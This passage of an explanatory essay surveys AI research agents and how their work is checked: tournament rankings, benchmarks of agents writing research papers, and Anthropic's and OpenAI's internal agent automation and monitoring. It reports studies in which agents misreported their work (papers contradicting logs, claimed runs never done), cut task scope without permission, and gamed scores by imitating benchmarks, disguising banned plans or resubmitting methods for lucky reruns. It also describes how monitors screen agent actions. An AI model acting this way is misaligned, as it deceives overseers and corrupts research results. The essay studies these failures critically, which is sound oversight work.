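A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are. The system uses these measurements to group related ideas, remove duplicates and arrange comparisons so that similar hypotheses are more likely to be compared with each other. When it removes duplicates, the system is also deciding which hypotheses are redundant. Two hypotheses can be worded almost identically and still predict different results, and if the system merges them, it may miss an experiment that could have told them apart.

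### Debates and Elo ratings

The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which a model compares hypotheses two at a time and picks the better one. It compares highly ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn.

The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If a hypothesis has rating R and its opponent has rating S, its expected share of wins is

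E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

New hypotheses in Co-Scientist start with a rating of 1200. Against a hypothesis rated 1300, a new one is expected to win about 36% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(100/400))).

After each match, the standard Elo system adjusts the rating according to how surprising the result was:

new R = R + K × (result − E)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the change. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the newcomer would gain about 20 points for a win and lose about 12 for a loss.

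In Co-Scientist, a language model picks the winner, whereas in chess the rules determine it. The 36% is therefore the expected chance that the model will prefer the hypothesis, and does not directly measure the chance that the hypothesis is true. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that debates and tournaments in such systems usually amount to one model grading another.

A hypothesis that starts badly has few chances to recover. With K = 32, one that loses its first three matches to opponents rated 1200 falls to about 1154. The Ranking agent favours hypotheses that are new or near the top when it arranges matches, so it is then less likely to pick this one. The agent that improves hypotheses also concentrates on the top of the list. The short comparisons may also be less reliable. When Gottweis and colleagues tested a simple comparison prompt, it tended to favour whichever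 hypothesis came second, and the debate format reduced this bias.

At the end of a run, the scientists receive a ranked list of hypotheses and a summary of the leading ones. In a study of leukaemia drugs, the experts spent about three hours on the final review and selection. A hypothesis near the bottom of the list can therefore go untested even though no person or agent has decided that it is wrong.

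### Whether anyone tested the low-ranked ideas

Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory results in three areas. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system drew on a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three from the top of the list, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

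KIRA6 reached half of its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive of four leukaemia cell lines, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-cancerous line. But in two of the other leukaemia lines it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than in the non-cancerous line. The team stresses that these are early results in cell cultures.

For liver fibrosis, or scarring, experts picked three top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced signs of scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. The third area was how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had already made but not yet published.

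These single drugs, liver targets and bacterial hypotheses all came from the top of Co-Scientist's lists. The main account of the experiments includes no low-ranked candidates for comparison. Four of the eight single drugs worked, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Perhaps a similar share of the drugs far down the list would have worked. The oncologists' judgement may also explain much of the success. Testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked drugs on the same laboratory plates would have provided a first answer with little extra work.

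There is some indirect evidence about low-rated outputs. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and compared each answer's Elo rating with whether it was correct. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ranking is therefore somewhat informative when the correct answer is already known, but it may be less so for open research questions.

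Human experts gave weaker support. They ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models for 11 research goals. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, the best of the four. Random ordering would have produced an average of 2.5.

Outsiders can check only part of how Google's Co-Scientist works, because Google has published the prompts and a simplified version of the program's logic but not the full source code. Scientists can apply for access to run the system.

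### Shared records of failure

Other systems store the directions that agents have tried and abandoned. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of three agents that analyse results and six that run experiments. The team keeps "dead-end registries", which list each failed direction, the change in performance and the reason for rejecting it. Such an entry is more useful to an auditor than a low Elo rating, because it is based on an experiment that someone could repeat.

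A shared record also lets one mistake spread, because a single entry can steer the whole team away from an idea. All nine agents use the same model, so an agent that reads a bad reason for rejection may well find it convincing. The five coding failures in the evaluation of the AI Scientist show how this could happen. If a registry had listed micro-batching as a dead end because one agent couldn't program it, later agents would have avoided a technique that works.

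*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes some protection against this. A separate curator agent turns the code, logs and reasoning from a failed attempt into a short record. Before other agents propose an experiment, they must read the relevant records and either adopt or reject each one. For example, an agent with an hour of computing time could reasonably reject a record based on a five-minute run. People can revise the records at any time.

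Registries of this kind cover only what an agent has tried. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an idea that would never enter one. The model qwen3.7-max, working on a task about battery degradation, read a paper and acknowledged that its method worked, then chose a different question and a physics-based model of its own. It also considered a data-driven approach, but dismissed it for lack of an existing dataset. The agent dropped the paper's method during planning, so it had no failed experiment to record.

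### When repetition is replication

The newer version of The AI Scientist keeps a list of the settings and ablations it has tried so that it doesn't run them again. It does deliberately repeat some experiments, through replication nodes that run the same experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a program. It then reports the average result and the spread. Running an experiment again with the same settings and seed should give nearly the same answer, so the system changes the seed to measure how much the result depends on chance.

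One manuscript in the evaluation by Beel and colleagues included a claim that needed repeated runs to test: that an algorithm had cut training time from 116 seconds to 115. Suppose that identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, an invented figure. If each version of the algorithm runs n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 2√(2/n) seconds. With one run each, that is about 2.8 seconds, nearly three times the claimed improvement. With 32 runs each, it falls to half a second, and a one-second gain would begin to stand out. An agent that rejected the extra runs as redundant could not tell whether the improvement was real.

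The e-fold cross-validation experiment had a similar fault. The AI Scientist did not rerun the standard method alongside the new one, and the new method appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues explain that e-fold cross-validation cannot improve performance by design, because it can only save energy. Rerunning the standard method under the same conditions might have exposed the error.

Replicating published work can reveal that the original result was wrong, but a novelty filter discourages replication because a proposal to repeat an experiment closely resembles existing work. The template version of the AI Scientist has instructions to act as an ambitious PhD student hoping to publish a significant contribution, and its filter would probably discard a plain replication. Gottweis and colleagues concede that Co-Scientist may pass on irreproducible findings from the papers it reads,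 and that it has little access to negative results. Replications would help with both problems, but Co-Scientist favours novel hypotheses by default.

Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacteria was valuable because it matched an unpublished discovery, which gave the researchers a way to test the system. If the discovery had already been published, a good literature search would have shown that the hypothesis was known.

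Agents are also unreliable at replicating results. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) found that when agents failed to reproduce a result, the most common reasons were that they left the procedure incomplete or departed from the original method. A shared registry could store such a failure as a dead end, even though it is not evidence against the original finding. Someone needs to check that the agent ran the experiment it was supposed to repeat before the entry stops other agents from trying again.

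## Into the Unknown: agents that decide their own work is finished

The AI Scientist's final stages end when its budget runs out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead let agents decide when their work was finished. The team gave nine agents 15 open research problems each and set no time limit. The agents produced 135 papers, with code and logs. None met all the conditions for its problem, and 114 failed a check on whether the paper honestly described the work.

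### The task

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories, drew on their own papers to propose follow-ups that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. One asked how much hardware noise a method for quantum computers can tolerate before its answers go wrong. Another wanted a faster way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. About half of the problems had no single number to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

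Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a written task that disclosed every condition for grading. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks and the grading criteria from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The conditions covered three things:

- integrity: the paper's claims match the code and logs;
- completeness: the required files and records are present;
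- sufficiency: the results reach the standard that the scientist set.

In early trials, agents often ended their sessions without a complete submission. Lee and colleagues therefore relaunched each agent in the same workspace for up to five rounds. Each time, the agent assessed what was there, and the relaunching stopped once it judged its submission complete. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the released records and noted that this completion check much more often failed to run for some Claude-based agents than for others. Some of the differences between agents may therefore come from the software around them.

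### What the agents handed in

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

Of the 114 papers with integrity failures, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one fault. Only two contained hard-coded results, which are numbers typed into the program and presented as computed. Many of the faults were smaller than the word "integrity" suggests. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

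Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers by hand in 18 of the submissions and found 53 that the records did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else, such as the result of a different experiment or a standard deviation that the paper presented as an average. The other six did not appear in the files, possibly because the agent computed them and never saved them. A simple search of the files for each number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, so an agent that checked its paper this way would miss most of these errors.

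Longer runs did not produce better papers. The median run lasted 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed nothing. Lee and colleagues also compared runs by the same agent on different problems and found no relation between running time and the share of criteria passed. A short run is therefore poor evidence that an agent stopped too soon.

### 41 out of 41

In one run, Claude Fable 5 checked its work repeatedly and still missed a gap. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions with a setting called n_k at both 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them only at 7.

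The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This checker took its list of experiments from the launcher, and it correctly reported that all 41 runs on that list were complete, with no outputs missing. The plan also included four experiments at n_k = 6, but they were not on the launcher's list, so the agent never ran them. In later reviews, the agent kept trusting the checker and did not go back to the plan.

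More relaunches would not have helped as long as the agent kept consulting the same list. Comparing the plan with the finished runs would have exposed the gap at once. Liu's method for deciding when an agent may stop, described earlier, avoids this error because the agent does not write the list of requirements.

### Lenient checks, smaller tasks and uncorrected problems

Lee and colleagues searched the records of 64 runs for three kinds of behaviour they defined in advance. Claude Opus 5 marked possible instances, and three of the researchers checked each one. The three agreed at first on 156 of the 192 verdicts and settled the other 36 by discussion.

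| Behaviour | Runs, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Lenient self-verification: accepting a limited check as proof that a broader requirement is met, or accepting a result despite contrary evidence | 58 |
| Insufficient backtracking: recognising an unmet requirement and writing it up instead of fixing it | 34 |
| Self-directed scope reduction: replacing required work with less or easier work, without permission | 21 |

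The paper describes the sample as covering all nine agents, but its list of audited runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check. The rates therefore mostly describe the weaker agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other agent that passed, had 12 runs in the sample, including all six without lenient self-verification. This fits the idea that stricter checking leads to more honest papers, but one agent is weak evidence for it.

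Lenient checks often tested the form of a paper and missed its content. In a project on molecular energies, Claude Opus 4.8 declared a table of features complete. It later searched the paper for placeholders, compilation errors and outdated phrases, found none, and announced that every check had passed. More than 500 steps after first calling the table complete, it noticed that the table listed 17 features and the method used 27. (Ignoring contrary evidence, the other half of the definition, is a subject of the study of 25,000 runs discussed below.)

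Agents often start reducing the scope of a task by deciding that some of the work is redundant. One task required runs of a new quantum method on four test problems, each with two hardware layouts. Claude Opus 4.8 ran all four problems on the second layout but only two on the first. For those two, the new method produced the same circuits as the old one. The model concluded that the same would hold for the remaining two problems, which were the most computationally demanding, and copied the old method's results for them. It then checked for completion only on the second layout, but marked all eight combinations as passed.

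The task asked for records of executed runs, so an agent that replaces a run with an argument should not report the run as done, even though the inference about the circuits may well be right.

The auditors were sometimes stricter than a scientist would be. In another project, the same model ran a baseline once instead of the required ten times, because it involved no randomness and would have given the same result each time. The auditors acknowledged this reason but also counted the change as scope reduction. Skipping nine identical runs seems sensible, and the only real objection is that nobody had authorised it.

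Insufficient backtracking, or failing to go back and fix earlier work, is harder to judge because it can look like candour. In a study of atomic collisions, Claude Opus 5 found that it had calibrated its model with a settling period of 1 picosecond but used 8 picoseconds in its main simulations. It wrote that repeating the calibration "would have cost another campaign and we did not do it." A human group might write the same thing under a deadline, but this agent had none, so avoiding another campaign was a weak reason to stop.

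GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar choice in a project on modelling forces between atoms. After many attempts, its method still missed the target for learning from less data and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged this, made the shortfall the focus of the paper and checked that its records were complete. The paper would not mislead readers about the result, but the agent was now judging its work by whether the paper was finished rather than whether the method worked.

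### How reliable the judge is

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and a contestant, and it came first. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed in at least three gradings.

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the people who wrote the original papers to each read follow-ups by three agents, without knowing which agent had written which. Lee's team split the readers' answers into separate criticisms and compared them with the judge's verdicts.

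| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the grading criteria | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the proposed follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is its quality or impact near that of your original paper? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This is good evidence that the judge notices the faults scientists notice. It is much weaker evidence on whether the judge fails work that a scientist would accept, because the comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms. It is also weak evidence about the 114 integrity failures, because the scientists were assessing papers, while the integrity criteria mostly involve checking a paper against its code and logs.

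Repeated gradings give some reassurance about the integrity verdicts, although a judge can make the same mistake every time. GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each and reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers tried as an alternative judge, did so for 69.2%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions using the same criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed six. Claude passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that it had passed. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert. Both found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in those of the open-weight agents, whose model parameters are public. GPT-6 Astra's high score is therefore probably not due only to a model favouring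 its own work. The figure of 114 is less certain, and a different judge might well have produced a noticeably lower one.

### Whether the grading is too strict

A submission had to meet every criterion, which can make good work look bad. The integrity check had about 18 criteria per paper. If an agent met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸).

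Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, under which a submission passes a condition if it meets at least 90% of the criteria. The table gives the number of papers that passed, out of 15 for each agent.

| Agent | Integrity, every criterion | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
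| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictness of the rule matters for the best three agents, but it does not explain the results of the other six, which met only 54–67% of the integrity criteria on average. Even under the looser rule, at most eight of the 135 papers could have passed all three conditions. The maximum is four for GPT-6 Astra, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for Claude Opus 5.5, because an agent cannot have more papers that pass all three conditions than papers that pass the condition it met least often.

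Other features of the grading are harder to defend. Inadequate files or records affected 128 of the 135 submissions, but the problem could be as minor as a missing timestamped plan file. Sometimes the agent may not have been at fault. In the project on atomic collisions, reference data that the organisers were supposed to supply were missing and the rules forbade generating new data, yet the submission was marked down for lacking them. In another project, the folder the judge received lacked prediction files that the agent had loaded and analysed, and the auditors found no sign that the agent had deleted them.

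The scientists' targets may also be out of reach for anyone, since these are open problems and no human team has attempted them under the same criteria. A careful paper reporting that the hoped-for improvement does not exist could fail on sufficiency. The headline result of zero is therefore a poor measure of how far agents are from competent research. The mismatches between papers and logs are more worrying, because an agent can describe its work accurately even when the experiment fails.

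### When the original authors judge the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* takes a different approach to grading. Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and his colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors reviewed its work. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has been given data unlike what it was built for.

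Each agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension. It also had $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for graphics processors. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, too little novelty, and unclear prose. The tabular-data agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

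Both agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones, then dropped them, perhaps wrongly, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. The personas agent had planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two.

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, so lenient self-checks do not explain the agents' failure. It also raised Nguyen's objection that six failed statistics do not rule out all the others. The verdict was accurate and the agents had enough money to act on it, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent and a paper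 below their own standard.

Two cases can show that this happens, but not how often. Kirgis and his colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one system probably doesn't explain them. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the agents' own reviewer made many of the same criticisms. Both questions called for some originality, and agents might do better on more routine research.

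The experiment does not show whether the subagent could serve as a stopping rule. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. An agent told to continue until such a reviewer approved its work might never stop.

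## Anthropic and OpenAI: agents that carry out part of the companies' own research

The researchers in the experiments above could read their agents' logs and ask other scientists to assess the work. Most research inside AI companies is secret, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each released figures on how much of their own research is now done by agents. An Anthropic study from August 2026 describes in more detail how such agents choose, test and drop ideas.

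### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that measures how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. Anthropic rates the work on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, an AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

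Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached AL5.

These figures measure work rather than decisions. A person who gives Claude a high-level prompt has chosen the question, but Claude may reject odd results, skip a control experiment or give up on an approach before that person sees anything. The definition of "leads" seems to cover both a supervisor who reads every log and one who reads only the final summary.

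Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The records may also underrepresent work that agents did alone, because nobody needed to discuss it. Still, rating errors would have to be very large, or have changed a lot between February and August, to explain the whole rise.

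Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had listed choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end among the things that people still did better, according to a summary by gentic.news. The summary also reports that, when suggested next steps in research sessions were compared, the best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures depend heavily on who judged the suggestions. Even at 64%, a laboratory that always followed the model would miss the better step about a third of the time.

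### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the software had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million this way, though the researchers who set the tasks presumably read some of the others.

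Mint reports that Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch immediate threats and behaviours that develop gradually across several agents. Both systems would probably classify an agent that wrongly abandons a promising experiment as harmless. Because people receive the most alarming cases, they can learn little from them about how often agents make ordinary scientific mistakes. Neither Raj nor Mint mentions any review of abandoned experiments.

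### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

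On that description, people still decide whether to trust a whole project's results and whether to stop the project. As evidence, OpenAI sorts the text that its coding agents produce by type of work, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share. But the amount of text is a poor measure of decisions, because an agent may write thousands of words of code for an experiment and then need only one line to call it a failure. Monitoring experimental runs is one of the kinds of agent work that grew notably between January and August, and an agent that watches a run may well be the first to judge that it has gone wrong.

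By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio also suggests how hard the agents are to supervise, since if a workday is eight hours, the average researcher would have about 25 hours of agent activity to follow each day.

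In the six months before the report, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is evidence of real oversight, because someone noticed a problem, or at least a choice to make, and changed what the agent did next. But OpenAI does not break down the reasons, so an intervention could have corrected a bad scientific judgement or merely fixed a broken tool.

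An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates are therefore least informative about open questions, where nobody knows the right answer and an agent's judgement matters most. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and wants shared standards. It reports that researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but it describes no procedure for re-examining experiments that agents dropped.

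### The automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. These included deception, complying with "jailbreak" prompts that disguise harmful requests, and sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

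Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, starting from a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its top choice. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another check compared the code with the paper.

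If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, and continued for 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

The system froze each paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to suit the outcome. This helps anyone auditing the methods later, but it does not cover the candidates that an agent ranked lower and never wrote up.

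### How a method won or lost

The agents tried to improve scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before the agent trained it, and the optimum is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of this gap that a method closes on each benchmark. A method that closes 10% of the gap on each of three benchmarks therefore scores 0.10, while one that closes 50% on two of them and nothing on the third scores 0.

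This rule favours methods that change behaviour broadly, for good reason, since Chen and colleagues found that optimising for a single benchmark gave results that did not generalise. But it also puts a strong remedy for part of the problem at the bottom of the leaderboard, where later agents have little reason to pick it up. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

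The team tested the winning methods on a further benchmark for each failure. The agents never saw these benchmarks, and the operating system blocked access to the data. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The team then used the hidden benchmark results to pick one of the leading methods for each failure, and tried it in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is strong evidence that the methods the agents kept work on these measures.

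The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

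In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so this result is less convincing than the tests on hidden data.

### What the agents passed over

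The agents explored a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem.

They also ran two agents that could test a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. In the Petri audit, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The ordinary search therefore probably missed a better approach to power seeking, although one extra run is weak evidence.

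The team did 30 further runs, each starting from a human researcher's proposal. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it for something clearly better after giving it "a fair try", and the agent judged what counted as fair. These runs scored about as well as runs in which agents chose their own direction, which could mean that the human ideas added nothing or that the agents dropped them too early.

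Every method an agent tested left a paper, a copy of the code and a score, which is more than most abandoned research leaves. But in the main text, Chen and colleagues describe no human review of the methods that lost, and software does nearly all the checks they describe there.

One check looked for cheating. After each run, a monitor scanned everything the agents had written and done, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. The team reported none of those 39 as a winner. Some agents had imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Repeating a run is good practice if a researcher averages the scores, as the newer AI Scientist does, but counting only the highest score is misleading.

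Chen and colleagues want agents to get better at deciding what to try first and when to stop an experiment early. They also suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. This would save a lot of time on experiments that take days, but if the model wrongly predicted that a method would fail, the method would never get a score.

### Review by models and by sample

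The main argument for letting models do most of the reviewing is volume. Chen and colleagues say that their agents produce far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. They say an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Software can read every transcript, and people can then concentrate on the few that seem most serious.

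In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this may not be enough. They argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages its work, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The danger is greatest on tasks with no clear standard of success. Such errors could leave a company confident that an unsafe model was safe.

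Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such tasks, and they chose problems with existing benchmarks partly for that reason. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so any blind spot it has may affect all three steps.

Checking a random sample of the discarded work would help. Retraining 300 losing methods would take only about 150 hours on a single processor, plus the time for scoring. If none of the 300 beat the winner on the hidden benchmark, where the winner failed, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the losing methods would (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). The 1,601 could still include up to about 16 better methods, but the team would know far more than it could learn from the leaderboard alone.

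### The case against self-measurement

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company that measures its own automation chooses how to define it, which data to use and when to publish. It may have reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure, since a high one could impress investors but also alarm regulators.

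METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its wording and how coarse its questions were, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR kept these objections in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

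Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR much more information. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR studied internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI caused much of the speedup. It cautioned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much. METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models.

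Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected the report. Globaia adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

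Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for methods that succeeded, and it also applies to failures, since a list of dead ends would save a competitor time. Companies may therefore be reluctant to publish the records that an outside auditor of discarded research would need.

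METR assessed whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Both questions are about speed, and METR could answer them without examining whether agents had dropped the right experiments.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to a more lasting arrangement: embedding evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data "comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the access as comparable to what Anthropic gives its employees, which could mean something quite different. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment.

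Anthropic says that the evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, such as the automation index and agent oversight figures. That would let outsiders test the 26% figure, perhaps by rating a sample of the same work. The stated tasks do not explicitly include reviewing research decisions. An evaluator with the promised access might be able to request a random set of abandoned experiments, but only if the risk teams can see them too.

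In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish said that METR's assessment had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it. He called the assessment a good example of why outside evaluators are useful, but did not name the embedded evaluators or say when they would start. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's evaluation of publicly available models, that such progress was by then becoming harder to judge from outside.

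## What reasoning traces show: a study of 25,000 agent runs

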